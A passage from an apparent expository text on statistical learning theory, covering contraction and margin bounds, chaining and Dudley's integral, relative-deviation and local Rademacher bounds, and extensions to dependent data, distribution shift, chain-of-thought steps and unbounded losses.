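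E sup over U of Σ σ_i φ_i(u(x_i)) ≤ L · E sup over U of Σ σ_i u(x_i)

The proof removes the functions φ_i one at a time. Hold all the signs except σ_n fixed, and write Q(u) for the sum of the first n − 1 terms. Averaging over σ_n gives

½ sup over u, v of [ Q(u) + Q(v) + φ_n(u(x_n)) − φ_n(v(x_n)) ]

The final difference is at most L|u(x_n) − v(x_n)|. Exchanging u and v does not affect Q(u) + Q(v), so we may always put the larger value first and drop the absolute value. The expression is then at most

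½ sup over u of [ Q(u) + L u(x_n) ] + ½ sup over v of [ Q(v) − L v(x_n) ]

This is the average over σ_n of sup [Q(u) + σ_n L u(x_n)], with L u(x_n) in place of φ_n(u(x_n)). Repeating the step for the other examples finishes the proof. Bartlett and Mendelson's version, with an absolute value inside the supremum, has an extra factor of 2 and requires φ(0) = 0.

The error count itself is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 1 to 0 as the output crosses zero. To get around this, we can use a sloping function that lies above it. With labels +1 and −1, the margin of u on an example is Y u(X), which is positive when the sign of u is correct and large when u is also far from zero. For a chosen γ > 0, the ramp loss φ_γ equals 1 for margins up to 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at γ and stays there. It is never below the error count, and it is (1/γ)-Lipschitz. If we apply the data-dependent bound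 to the ramp loss and then use contraction, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, every u in U satisfies

P( Y u(X) ≤ 0 ) ≤ (1/n) Σ φ_γ(Y_i u(X_i)) + (2/γ) R̂ad(U) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The first term on the right is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ. For linear functions, the second is at most 2Br/(γ√n). With B = r = 1 and γ = 0.1, the last two terms add up to 0.24 at 10,000 examples and 0.024 at a million.

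The learner has to choose γ before seeing the data, but the best choice depends on the margins. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, remove this restriction. They prove the bound for γ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and give each value a share of the failure probability. Any other γ up to 1 is at most twice some value on this list, so rounding it down at most doubles the complexity term. The extra term for covering the list is √( ln log₂(2/γ) / n ), which is only 0.012 for γ = 0.1 and n = 10,000.

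They also show that the factor 1/γ is necessary in general. In their example, an input is an infinite list of independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1, with the k-th divided by √(2 ln(k + 1)). Every correct label is +1, and the k-th function outputs the k-th entry, so each function errs half of the time. But among somewhat more than 2^n functions, one is almost certain to be positive on all n training examples, with a margin of roughly 0.85/√n. The complexity of the class is also of order 1/√n, so its ratio to the margin does not shrink as n grows. A penalty that grew more slowly than 1/γ would go to zero, even though this function's training error and true error differ by 1/2.

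### Averages, votes and layers

Several rules give the complexity of a class in terms of simpler classes. Enlarging a class can't lower its complexity, and multiplying every function by c multiplies the complexity by |c|. In the convention without an absolute value, adding one fixed function to every member doesn't change the complexity. If a class consists of all sums of a function from one class and a function from another, its complexity is the sum of the two classes' complexities.

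A class and its convex hull have the same Rademacher complexity. The convex hull contains all weighted averages of the class's members, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For any signs, the signed sum of a weighted average is the same weighted average of the members' signed sums, so it can't exceed the largest of them.

This rule applies to voting methods such as AdaBoost, which trains simple classifiers one after another, giving more weight each time to the examples that the latest one got wrong, and then takes a weighted vote. With outputs of +1 and −1, the vote is a weighted average, and its margin is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the share for the wrong one. The complexity term in the margin bound is therefore the same for a vote among ten classifiers as among ten thousand. If the simple classifiers come from a class of VC dimension d, Koltchinskii and Panchenko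 obtain a term of order (1/γ)√(d/n), which removes a logarithmic factor from a 1998 result of Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee.

Votes among threshold rules on the line show how the margin limits a very rich class. If the rules may output +1 on either side of their thresholds, a vote among enough of them can produce any labeling of any number of points, so the class of votes has infinite VC dimension. But each rule changes its output by 2 at one place, so a weighted average of the rules changes by at most 2 in total along the line. Switching from a margin of γ on one label to a margin of γ on the other requires a change of at least 2γ, so a vote with margin at least γ on every example can switch labels at most 1/γ times. Random labels on 10,000 points switch about 5,000 times, so a vote that fits them has a margin of at most 0.0002 on some example, and the bound is vacuous at that γ. At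 γ = 0.5, the complexity and confidence terms together are at most 0.17.

In experiments, boosting tends to produce large margins, so the bound helps explain its success. Koltchinskii and Panchenko consider this explanation partial and mostly qualitative. They conjecture that boosting also does well because its votes come from a small part of the convex hull with much lower complexity than the whole.

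The same rules apply to neural networks layer by layer. Suppose each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, with absolute weights adding up to at most B, and then applies an L-Lipschitz function. The weighted sum multiplies the complexity by at most B, by the convex-hull and scaling rules, and the function multiplies it by at most L, by contraction. For l layers, Koltchinskii and Panchenko obtain a complexity term of order (BL)^l/γ, up to a factor of 2 per layer for some activation functions. An earlier bound by Bartlett had (BL)^(l(l+1)/2)/γ^l. With BL = 10, three layers and γ = 0.1, these factors are 10,000 and a billion. The newer bound does not depend on the number of neurons in each layer, but it still grows exponentially with depth when BL is above 1.

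## Removing the extra logarithm and reaching faster rates

For threshold rules on 10,000 examples, counting labelings bounds the Rademacher complexity by 0.021, but its actual value is 0.008. The extra factor grows like √(ln n). It comes from the union bound, which gives the same value whether the 10,001 labelings are unrelated or, as here, nearly identical to their neighbors.

A second source of looseness remains even when the complexity term is exact. The proof uses the same bound on the gap between training and true error for every hypothesis, but training error fluctuates less for hypotheses with low true error. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation of the training error is 0.005 for a hypothesis with a true error of 1/2 and about 0.001 for one with a true error of 1%. A learner that minimizes training error will mostly return hypotheses with low true error.

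### Covering numbers

To use the similarity between hypotheses, we need a distance between their loss functions on the sample:

ρ(f, g) = √( (1/n) Σ [f(Z_i) − g(Z_i)]² )

For losses of 0 and 1, ρ² is the fraction of examples on which f and g differ. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions in F such that every function in F lies within ε of at least one of them.

Suppose again that every correct label is 0, so that each threshold errs on the first k of the 10,000 sorted inputs. If we keep one threshold for every 21 values of k, we get a cover of 477 thresholds, and every other threshold differs from one of these on at most 10 examples. Replacing each threshold with the nearest one in the cover therefore changes a signed average by at most 0.001. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of the cover by 0.0176, so the complexity of the full class is at most 0.0186.

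This is only slightly better than 0.021. A single cover must be fine enough to keep the replacement error near 1/√n. That takes about √n thresholds, and ln √n is still half of ln n.

### Chaining

Chaining removes the logarithm by using covers at many scales. Let ε_k = 2^(−k), take a smallest cover at each scale, and let π_k(f) be the member of the k-th cover nearest to f. Losses lie in [0, 1], so at scale 1 a single function covers the class. Then

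f = π_0(f) + Σ_{k=1}^{K} [π_k(f) − π_{k−1}(f)] + [f − π_K(f)]

The first term is the same function for every f, so its signed average has mean zero. The last term contributes at most ε_K, which tends to zero as K grows. This leaves the sum of the increments.

By the triangle inequality, the k-th increment has size at most ε_k + ε_{k−1} = 3ε_k. It is determined by one function from each of two covers, so there are at most N(ε_k)² different increments at this scale. Massart's lemma bounds their largest expected signed average by

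(3ε_k/√n) √(2 ln N(ε_k)²) = 6 ε_k √( ln N(ε_k) / n )

Fine scales have many increments, but the increments are short. For thresholds with n = 10,000, the contributions are:

| Scale ε | Functions in the cover | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.0250 |
| 1/4 | 8 | 0.0216 |
| 1/8 | 32 | 0.0140 |
| 1/16 | 127 | 0.0083 |
| 1/32 | 527 | 0.0047 |
| 1/64 | 2,001 | 0.0026 |
| 1/128 | 10,001 | 0.0014 |

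The last cover contains every labeling, so the chain can stop there. In general, we can replace the sum with an integral. Between ε_k/2 and ε_k the covering number is at least N(ε_k), so each term is at most twice the matching piece of the area under the curve √(ln N(ε)). This gives Dudley's entropy integral:

R̂ad(F) ≤ (12/√n) ∫_0^{1/2} √( ln N(ε) ) dε

*AI4SLT* (2026) contains a Lean proof of a more general version, which covers any random process whose increments have tails like those of a normal variable.

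The contributions in the table add up to 0.078, which is worse than the 0.021 from plain counting. Multiplied by √n, the chaining sum for thresholds stays below 9 at every sample size, while the corresponding factor from counting, ½√(2 ln n), grows without limit. Chaining therefore improves the order of the bound, but the counting factor grows so slowly that, with these constants, chaining gives the smaller bound only beyond 10^50 examples.

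### Haussler's packing bound

To apply Dudley's integral to a class of VC dimension d, we need covering numbers that don't grow with n. David Haussler proved such a bound in 1995. In the form that *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) gives, it is

N(ε) ≤ (4e²/ε²)^d

A slightly weaker bound has a short proof. Take M functions from the class, every two of which differ on more than a fraction ε² of the sample, and draw m examples from the sample at random. A given pair agrees on all of them with probability at most exp(−mε²). With m = 2 ln M/ε², this is 1/M². There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so some draw separates them all, and the M functions produce M different labelings of only m points. By the counting lemma,

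M ≤ (em/d)^d = ( 2e ln M / (dε²) )^d

Since ln M is small compared with M, this bounds M in terms of d and ε alone. A collection of the largest possible size is also a cover, because any function farther than ε from all its members could be added to make it larger.

Haussler removed the factor ln M with a harder argument, which Bernard Chazelle later simplified. *Hitting Sets when the Shallow Cell Complexity is Small* (2023) restates the proof. It links two labelings of the drawn points if they differ at exactly one point. In a class of VC dimension d, there are at most d times as many links as labelings. If many well-separated functions still shared a labeling, each new point would split many of them and create new links. Weighted by the number of functions involved, these links would exceed the limit. A number of points proportional to d/ε² is therefore enough to give, on average, at least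 half as many labelings as functions. *A Note on the Size-Sensitive Packing Lemma* (2015) uses the same proof to derive a version of the result that also depends on the sizes of the sets.

With Haussler's bound, the entropy integral is at most about 1.29√d. Multiplying by 12/√n, and by the 2 from symmetrization, gives

E sup over H of (R(h) − R̂(h)) ≤ 31 √(d/n)

The weaker bound would also give √(d/n), with a larger constant. No bound that depends only on d and n can have a smaller order, because the Rademacher complexity is about 0.4√(d/n) when the inputs are spread evenly over d points that the class shatters.

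### Classes of real-valued functions

Covers also work for real-valued functions. Two such functions rarely agree exactly on a sample, so an infinite class usually produces infinitely many loss vectors and counting them gives no finite bound, but a finite cover can still contain a vector close to each one.

One way to build a cover is to put a grid on the parameters. Suppose a class has p parameters between −B and B, and changing each of them by at most t changes the loss by at most Λt. In this setting, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, use the bound

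N(ε) ≤ (2BΛ/ε + 1)^p

Two networks that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter now usually share a grid point, whereas they counted as separate networks in the finite-class bound. Dudley's integral gives a complexity of order √(p/n), up to a factor that depends on the logarithm of BΛ. For networks with the smooth activation function tanh, Λ can grow exponentially with depth, in which case its logarithm grows linearly with depth.

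For very rich classes, the integral diverges at zero. For example, functions of four variables with bounded slope have ln N(ε) of order 1/ε⁴, so √(ln N(ε)) is of order 1/ε². We can instead stop the chain at a scale s and accept an error of s for the part left over. Up to constants, the bound becomes s + 1/(s√n), which is smallest at s = n^(−1/4). This gives a rate of n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 examples, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n.

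### Relative deviations

Chaining leaves the second weakness in place, because it still bounds the largest gap. Vapnik and Chervonenkis addressed this in their 1974 book by dividing each gap by √R(h), which is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the training error when R(h) is small. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, prove the inequality

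P( sup over H of (R(h) − R̂(h)) / √R(h) > ε ) ≤ 4 G(2n) exp(−nε²/4)

The first step symmetrizes the ratio. If a hypothesis has a ratio above ε, its true error must exceed ε², because R̂(h) is at least 0. We may assume nε² > 1, since the bound is otherwise vacuous, so the hypothesis has an expected number of errors above 1 on the ghost sample. The probability that a binomial count with mean above 1 reaches its mean is more than 1/4. When it does, replacing R(h) by the ghost error keeps the ratio

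(R̂′(h) − R̂(h)) / √( ½ [R̂(h) + R̂′(h) + 1/n] )

above ε. The factor 4 in front of the bound comes from this probability. Cortes and colleagues point out that earlier publications had relied on the same fact about binomial counts without a full proof, which Greenberg and Mohri supplied.

Next, the proof swaps examples within pairs. A swap can change the sign of a term in the numerator, but it does not change the denominator, which depends only on the total number of errors. The number of pairs on which the loss differs is at most this total. Hoeffding's inequality for the signed sum therefore has a variance term no larger than n(R̂ + R̂′), which cancels against the denominator and leaves a bound of exp(−nε²/4) for every labeling. The union bound finishes the proof.

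Solving for R(h) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ for every hypothesis,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2√( R̂(h) u ) + 4u, where u = ( ln G(2n) + ln(4/δ) ) / n

If a hypothesis makes no errors on the sample, the bound reduces to 4u, which is of order d ln(n/d)/n. For half-spaces in ten dimensions with 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, u is at most 0.0098, so the true error is at most 0.039. The 1971 inequality gives 0.28, and the bound from Massart's and McDiarmid's inequalities gives 0.14. The relative bound's advantage shrinks as training error rises, and at a training error of 20% it allows a gap of 0.13 between true and training error.

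Bartlett and Lugosi (1998), in *An inequality for uniform deviations of sample averages from their means*, extend the result to real-valued losses by replacing the list of labelings with a cover of the class on the 2n points. They subtract a small constant from the gap before dividing, which leaves room for the ghost sample's own error, so the Chebyshev step works again and the factor in front is 2. They also find how many examples empirical risk minimization needs to come within ε of the best error L* in the class. Apart from the logarithm of a covering number, this number is of order L*/ε² or 1/ε, whichever is larger. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) symmetrizes a similar ratio for margin losses.

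### Normalizing by the variance

Dividing by √R(h) helps only when the error is small. A loss that is always close to 1/2 also has a small variance, but its mean is large. Panchenko (2003), in *Symmetrization Approach to Concentration Inequalities for Empirical Processes*, replaces the true error in the denominator with the sum of two variances: the true variance V(h) of the loss and its variance V̂(h) on the sample. For bounded functions from a class of VC dimension d, with high probability every hypothesis satisfies

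|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ 2U √( (V(h) + V̂(h)) / (1 − 4U²) ), where U = K√(d ln n / n) + √(t/n)

K is a constant, and t sets the confidence level. The bound is two-sided, whereas the classical inequality limits only how far the true error exceeds the training error.

The 1971 lemma halves ε to allow for noise in the ghost sample. Panchenko instead transfers a tail bound from the two-sample problem to the original one. Let ν be the squared difference between the two samples' averages, divided by a measure of the spread between them. Let ξ be the same ratio, but with the difference and the measure of spread each averaged over the ghost sample before squaring and dividing. Since x²/y is jointly convex for y > 0, ξ is at most the average of ν over the ghost sample, by Jensen's inequality. It follows that E(ξ − a)₊ ≤ E(ν − a)₊ for every real number a, where (x)₊ stands for max(x, 0).

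Suppose we have shown that P(ν ≥ t) ≤ Γ exp(−γt) with Γ ≥ 1. Then for t ≥ 1/γ and 0 ≤ a < t,

P(ξ ≥ t) ≤ E(ξ − a)₊ / (t − a) ≤ (1/(t − a)) ∫_a^∞ P(ν ≥ x) dx ≤ Γ exp(−γa) / ( γ(t − a) )

Choosing a = t − 1/γ gives P(ξ ≥ t) ≤ e · Γ exp(−γt). For smaller t the bound is at least 1, so it holds trivially. The transfer multiplies the tail bound by e and leaves the exponent unchanged.

It also explains the two variances. The spread in the denominator of ν is proportional to the average of [f(Z′_i) − f(Z_i)]². Its expectation over the ghost sample is the true variance plus the sample variance plus the squared gap between the true and sample means.

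Panchenko uses the same transfer for a short proof of a version of Talagrand's concentration inequality. Like McDiarmid's inequality, Talagrand's keeps the largest gap near its mean, but its width depends on the variances in the class. With losses in [0, 1] and variances of at most r, a version with explicit constants gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

sup over H of (R(h) − R̂(h)) ≤ 4 Rad(F) + √( 2r ln(1/δ) / n ) + 4 ln(1/δ) / (3n)

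For r = 0.01, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last two terms add up to 0.003, compared with 0.012 from McDiarmid's inequality. This form comes from *Local Rademacher Complexities* (Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson, 2005), which applies it to small parts of a class.

### Local Rademacher complexity

The Rademacher complexity of a whole class is usually at least of order 1/√n, so a bound that contains it cannot shrink faster than that. But empirical risk minimization returns a hypothesis near the best one, h₀, and the part of the class near h₀ can have much lower complexity.

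The excess loss g_h(z) = ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(h₀, z) has mean equal to the excess error of h. The minimizer ĥ has average excess loss at most 0 on the sample, so its excess error is at most the largest gap between the true and sample averages of g_h. Koltchinskii (2006), in *Local Rademacher Complexities and Oracle Inequalities in Risk Minimization*, describes how to apply this fact repeatedly. At first we know only that the excess error of ĥ is at most 1. The largest gap over the whole class gives a better bound, r₁. Since ĥ must be among the hypotheses with excess error at most r₁, the largest gap over these alone gives a smaller bound, r₂. The bounds approach a fixed point, where another round yields no improvement.

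Take a linear class with d dimensions under squared loss, with the weights restricted to a convex set and |h(X) − Y| at most 1. Moving from h₀ toward any other h in the class cannot lower the error, and expanding the square then shows that

R(h) − R(h₀) ≥ E (h(X) − h₀(X))²

Hypotheses with excess error at most r therefore lie within a mean squared distance r of h₀. Choose functions e_1, ..., e_d that span the class and are orthonormal under the input distribution, and write h − h₀ = Σ a_j e_j. The squared coefficients add up to at most r. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the local complexity is at most

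√r · √( Σ_j E [ (1/n) Σ_i σ_i e_j(X_i) ]² ) = √(rd/n)

because each of the d expectations equals 1/n. Squared loss changes by at most twice as much as h(X), so contraction contributes a factor of 2. Symmetrization contributes another, and the expected largest gap is at most 4√(rd/n).

Leaving out the confidence terms, we solve

r = 4√(rd/n), which gives r = 16d/n

With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the successive limits are 1, 0.126, 0.045, 0.027 and 0.021, and they approach 0.016. The first round gives the slow rate √(d/n), and the fixed point gives the faster rate d/n. The faster rate is the right order, since ordinary least squares with noise of variance σ² has an excess error of about σ²d/n.

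A complete proof must handle all hypotheses at once, including those far from h₀. To do this, Bartlett and colleagues shrink any g_h whose second moment T is larger than r, multiplying it by r/T so that its variance is at most r. Multiplying a bound on the shrunken function's gap by T/r then gives a bound on the original function's gap. This bound is a small fraction of the original function's mean, provided that T is at most a constant times that mean. Giné and Koltchinskii (2006), in *Concentration Inequalities and Asymptotic Results for Ratio Type Empirical Processes*, instead divide the class into slices of similar variance, apply Talagrand's inequality to each slice and combine the results with the union bound.

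The proven constants are large. For the linear class, Bartlett and colleagues bound the excess error by 705d/n + 49 ln(1/δ)/n. With d = 10 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.72 at 10,000 examples and 0.0072 at a million. They attribute the 705 to their proof technique and expect that more work would give much better constants.

The logarithm reappears for a class with losses of 0 and 1 and VC dimension d. Chaining inside a ball of radius √r starts at scale √r instead of 1, and at that scale the logarithm of Haussler's bound is already of order d ln(1/r). The local complexity is then of order √(rd ln(1/r)/n), and its fixed point is of order d ln(n/d)/n, the same order as with relative deviations. Some learners avoid this logarithm, but their guarantees do not come from uniform convergence.

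The fixed point can also be estimated from the sample. For kernel methods, it is at most a constant times

min over k of ( k/n + √( (1/n) Σ_{i>k} λ_i ) )

where λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ ... are the eigenvalues of the matrix with entries K(X_i, X_j)/n. Taking k = 0 gives the usual 1/√n. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, a k of order ln n gives a rate of ln n/n.

### The variance condition

Fast rates of this kind depend on a link between the variance and the mean of the excess loss. For some constant B, every hypothesis must satisfy

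E g_h² ≤ B · E g_h

Under the condition, a hypothesis with nearly the lowest error must also have nearly the same losses as h₀. In the linear example, |g_h| is at most 2|h − h₀|, so the condition holds with B = 4. It also holds with B = 1 when losses lie in [0, 1] and h₀ has no errors, because the excess loss then equals the loss, and the square of a number in [0, 1] is never larger than the number.

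The condition can fail when labels are noisy. Suppose h and h₀ disagree on a region of probability q, where h₀ is right with probability 1/2 + τ. The excess error of h is 2τq, but its excess loss is +1 or −1 throughout the region, so E g_h² = q. The condition then holds only if B is at least 1/(2τ). This bound grows without limit as τ approaches 0, which reflects the many examples needed to tell two nearly equal rules apart.

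Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov studied intermediate cases in classification, where E g_h² is at most B(E g_h)^κ for some κ between 0 and 1. If the local complexity is of order √(vd/n) for hypotheses with E g_h² ≤ v, the fixed-point equation becomes r = √(B r^κ d/n), up to constants. Its solution,

r = (Bd/n)^(1/(2−κ))

runs from √(d/n) at κ = 0 to d/n at κ = 1.

Squared loss needs the convexity assumption for the same reason. Let Y be 1 with probability 1/2 + τ and 0 otherwise, and let the class contain only the constant predictions 0 and 1. Their squared losses equal their 0-1 losses, so B must again be at least 1/(2τ). If we add all the constants in between, the best prediction becomes 1/2 + τ, and the condition holds with B = 4 for every τ.

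The condition can also fail when the choice between hypotheses does not matter. In an example of Koltchinskii's, each input is a list of N + 1 fair coin tosses, and the loss of the j-th function is the j-th toss. Every function has a true error of 1/2, so the learner's excess error is 0 whichever one it picks. But the functions are far apart, and the basic fixed-point bound is at least of order √(ln N/n). Koltchinskii obtains a bound of order 1/n by measuring how far each near-minimizer is from the closest minimizer, instead of how far near-minimizers are from one another. The distance to the closest minimizer is much harder to estimate from data.

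## What the data, the loss and the class must satisfy

Every bound so far assumes n independent examples from one distribution, losses between 0 and 1, and a class chosen before the data arrive. The proof uses each assumption at a particular step. Weaker assumptions can replace most of them, but often make the effective sample size smaller.

### Independent examples

The sign identity requires each training example and its ghost partner to be exchangeable given the other pairs. That is, (Z_i, Z′_i) and (Z′_i, Z_i) must have the same conditional distribution.

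The distribution may still differ from pair to pair. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) states the symmetrization lemma for independent examples from distributions P_1, ..., P_n. The ghost average then has mean (1/n) Σ R_i(h), where R_i(h) is the expected loss under P_i, so the lemma bounds the gap between the training error and this mean. If half the training photographs come from each of two cameras, the bound applies to an equal mix of the two, and the error on one camera alone could be twice the error on the mix.

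Repeated examples break exchangeability. Suppose a data set has 10,000 entries but only 100 distinct examples, each copied 100 times. Swapping one entry for an independent ghost example would leave 99 copies and one different example, which never happens in the original data. The proof still works if it swaps all copies of an example together, with one sign per group. But the sample then counts as only 100 examples, so the confidence term from McDiarmid's inequality rises from 0.0122 to 0.122.

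Text needs the same treatment. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) uses one sign for each training sequence rather than for each token (a word or word fragment). The tokens within a sequence may therefore depend on one another in any way, but a million tokens in 1,000 sequences count as only 1,000 examples.

Nong and Ledent study contrastive learning, which trains a model to place an example closer to another of its own class than to k examples from other classes. Practitioners build the tuples of k + 2 examples from one finite pool, so the same example appears in many tuples and the tuples do not fall into separate groups.

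The simplest case is a loss on pairs of examples. A pool of 10,000 independent examples contains about 50 million pairs, but at most 5,000 of them can be disjoint. Each ordering of the pool gives 5,000 disjoint pairs, and averaging their losses over all orderings gives the average loss over all pairs, a U-statistic. The supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema, so the expected largest gap between average loss and expected loss is no greater for all 50 million pairs than for 5,000 independent ones.

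Contrastive tuples need more care because the k other examples must not belong to the first example's class. An earlier analysis required a number of examples inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest class. Under mild assumptions on the class frequencies, Nong and Ledent's analysis requires a number proportional to k, ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the function class.

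### Data that depend on the past

In a time series, each example may depend on all earlier ones. If the dependence fades, we can cut the series into nearly independent blocks. The mixing coefficient β(a) measures the dependence between the past and the future across a gap of a steps. It is the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the one they would have if independent. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

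The method of independent blocks, which Bin Yu applied to empirical processes in 1994, divides the series into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a and treats the odd and even blocks separately. Neighboring odd blocks are a steps apart, so replacing all μ of them with independent blocks changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a). After this replacement, the proof can swap whole blocks.

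Suppose a stationary series, one whose distribution does not change over time, has 10,000 steps and β(a) = 2^(−a). Blocks of length 20 give μ = 250 and a replacement error of about 0.0002. At 95% confidence, McDiarmid's inequality then contributes 0.086 instead of 0.0122. Shorter blocks would give a larger effective sample but would approximate independence less well.

Blocks do not help when the dependence never fades, for example when past results decide what an experimenter measures next. Banerjee, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Random Quadratic Forms with Dependence*, handle some of these cases with a decoupled tangent sequence. They assume that the examples are independent given a second, hidden process. Each example gets a conditionally independent partner with the same distribution given the hidden process so far. If the hidden process is the true position of a moving object and the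 examples are noisy readings of it, the partner is a second reading of the same position. With the hidden process fixed, each example and its partner are exchangeable, even if earlier readings influenced later positions. The examples must still be random once the hidden process is fixed. If the hidden process recorded the readings themselves, each partner would equal its example, and swapping them would change nothing.

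Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari developed a version of symmetrization that does not need a hidden process. They draw each partner Z′_i from the distribution of Z_i given all earlier examples. Z_i and Z′_i are exchangeable given the past, but swapping them changes the history on which later examples depend, so the later examples depend on the earlier signs.

To allow for this, they place the examples on a binary tree. The signs σ_1, ..., σ_{i−1} determine a path from the root, turning left for −1 and right for +1, and z_i(σ_1, ..., σ_{i−1}) is the example where the path arrives. The sequential Rademacher complexity is

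sup over trees of E sup over F of (1/n) Σ σ_i f( z_i(σ_1, ..., σ_{i−1}) )

Let R̄(h) be the average over i of the expected loss of h on Z_i given the earlier examples. The expected largest value of R̄(h) − R̂(h) over h is at most twice the sequential complexity.

This bound is useless for threshold rules, as the following process shows. A fair coin decides every label, and the first input is 1/2. Each later input is the midpoint of the thresholds that still fit all the labels, so it lies to the right of the previous input after a label of 1 and to the left after a 0. After 10,000 steps, some threshold rule has made no errors, although no rule could predict any label better than chance. The gap is 1/2 at every sample size. The sequential complexity of thresholds is also 1/2, whereas their ordinary Rademacher complexity at 10,000 examples is 0.008.

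For linear functions with bounded weights, however, the bound Br/√n also holds on a tree. The bound came from expanding E ‖Σ σ_i x_i‖², where the cross terms vanish. They still vanish on a tree because x_j depends on the signs before σ_j but not on σ_j itself.

### The same distribution at test time

The equation R(h) = E′ R̂′(h) makes the ghost sample a substitute for future data. But the ghost examples come from the training distribution Q. If future examples come from another distribution D, the proof still bounds the error under Q, and the error under D needs an extra term:

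R_D(h) ≤ R_Q(h) + disc(D, Q), where disc(D, Q) = sup over H of |R_D(h) − R_Q(h)|

For losses between 0 and 1, this discrepancy is at most the total variation distance between D and Q, but it can be much smaller. Suppose the training inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the test inputs are uniform on the points 0.001, 0.002, ..., 1, and every correct label is 0. The total variation distance is then 1. The discrepancy is also 1 for the class of all rules, but it is only 0.001 for threshold rules. More data from Q does not reduce the discrepancy, and we cannot detect it from a sample from Q alone.

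The paper by Liang and colleagues shows how far symmetrization reaches when training and use differ. It concerns chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model works toward an answer in T steps of k tokens each. Training provides no complete solutions, only n independent examples of each step, and the i-th step has its own distribution D_i. A single predictor h handles all the steps. With each ghost example drawn from the same D_i as its partner, the usual proof gives

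E sup over H of Σ_i [R_i(h) − R̂_i(h)] ≤ 2T · E R̂ad(F)

where R_i and R̂_i are the true and training errors on step i, and R̂ad(F) is the complexity on all nT examples together. If this complexity falls like 1/√(nT), the bound on the summed gap grows like √(T/n). Separate bounds for each step would add up to order T/√n, which is ten times as much for 100 steps.

The lemma covers each step when the model starts from a correct partial solution. In use, the model continues from its own output, so Liang and colleagues need a different argument, which assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token. The model's partial solution is identical to the correct one until the first wrong step, so any chain that goes wrong contains a step that fails from a correct start. If the model outputs a wrong token in that step, the correct token had probability at most 1/2 and therefore a loss of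 at least ln 2. The average loss over the step's k tokens is then at least (ln 2)/k. If B is the largest possible loss, the expected loss on the final answer is at most Bk/ln 2 times the sum of the T expected step losses.

This factor can be large. If we cap the loss by treating every probability below 0.01 as 0.01, B is 4.6, and the factor for steps of ten tokens is about 66. With ten steps and an expected loss of 0.01 on each, the bound is 6.6 before we add the generalization gap. This is above the largest possible loss, so the bound is vacuous.

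If the training examples for step i come from a shifted distribution Q_i, the sum also includes disc(D_i, Q_i) for each step. These terms do not cover the partial solutions that the model produces after a mistake. The proof does not guarantee anything about the loss on those, so it uses the maximum loss B as the bound.

### Losses without an upper limit

The expectation version of symmetrization does not need bounded losses. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Rank-Independent Spectral Hypergraph Sparsification via Global-Dictionary Chaining*, state the lemma for any separable class whose suprema are measurable and have finite expectations. McDiarmid's inequality does require a bound. If losses range from 0 to B, replacing one example can change the largest gap by up to B/n, so the confidence term is B times as large as for losses between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models,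 is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. It has no upper limit, so Liang and colleagues cap it.

Without some control on large losses, training error can be far from true error even for a single hypothesis fixed in advance. Suppose the hypothesis has a loss of a million with probability one in a million, and 0 otherwise. Its true error is 1, but its training error is 0 on about 99% of samples of 10,000 examples.

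One repair is to clip the losses in the proof. Suppose the losses are nonnegative and E ℓ(h, Z)² ≤ v for every hypothesis, and replace each loss x with the smaller of x and B. Clipping cannot raise the training error. It lowers the true error by at most v/(4B), because x − B ≤ x²/(4B) for every x. It is also 1-Lipschitz, so by contraction it does not raise the complexity. Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the clipped losses gives, with probability at least 1 − δ for every hypothesis,

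R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad(F) + B √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) + v/(4B)

For v = 1, n = 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the best B is about 4.5, and the last two terms add up to 0.11. Even with the best B, these terms shrink only like n^(−1/4). Talagrand's inequality does better because its main term depends on the variance, not the range. With B = 25, the terms other than the complexity term add up to 0.044. They shrink like 1/√n, but the complexity term becomes 4 Rad(F).

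Clipping may be unnecessary if the randomness comes from normal variables. *AI4SLT* contains a Lean proof that a Lipschitz function of independent standard normal variables stays close to its mean. The variables are unbounded, but the function changes slowly as they change.

### A class fixed before the data

The class, like the list of labelings, must stay the same under every swap. If a learner built the lookup table from the sample and made it the only member of the class, the Rademacher complexity would be 0 despite the gap of 1/2. But a swap would have produced a different table, and so a different class. A learner may choose the class using separate data because the swaps do not involve those examples.

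Structural risk minimization avoids this problem because the learner lists the classes in advance. For nested classes H_1 ⊂ H_2 ⊂ ..., the proof gives the k-th class a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares add up to δ because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1). With F_k as the loss class of H_k, the union bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every k and every h in H_k,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2 Rad(F_k) + √( ln(k(k + 1)/δ) / (2n) )

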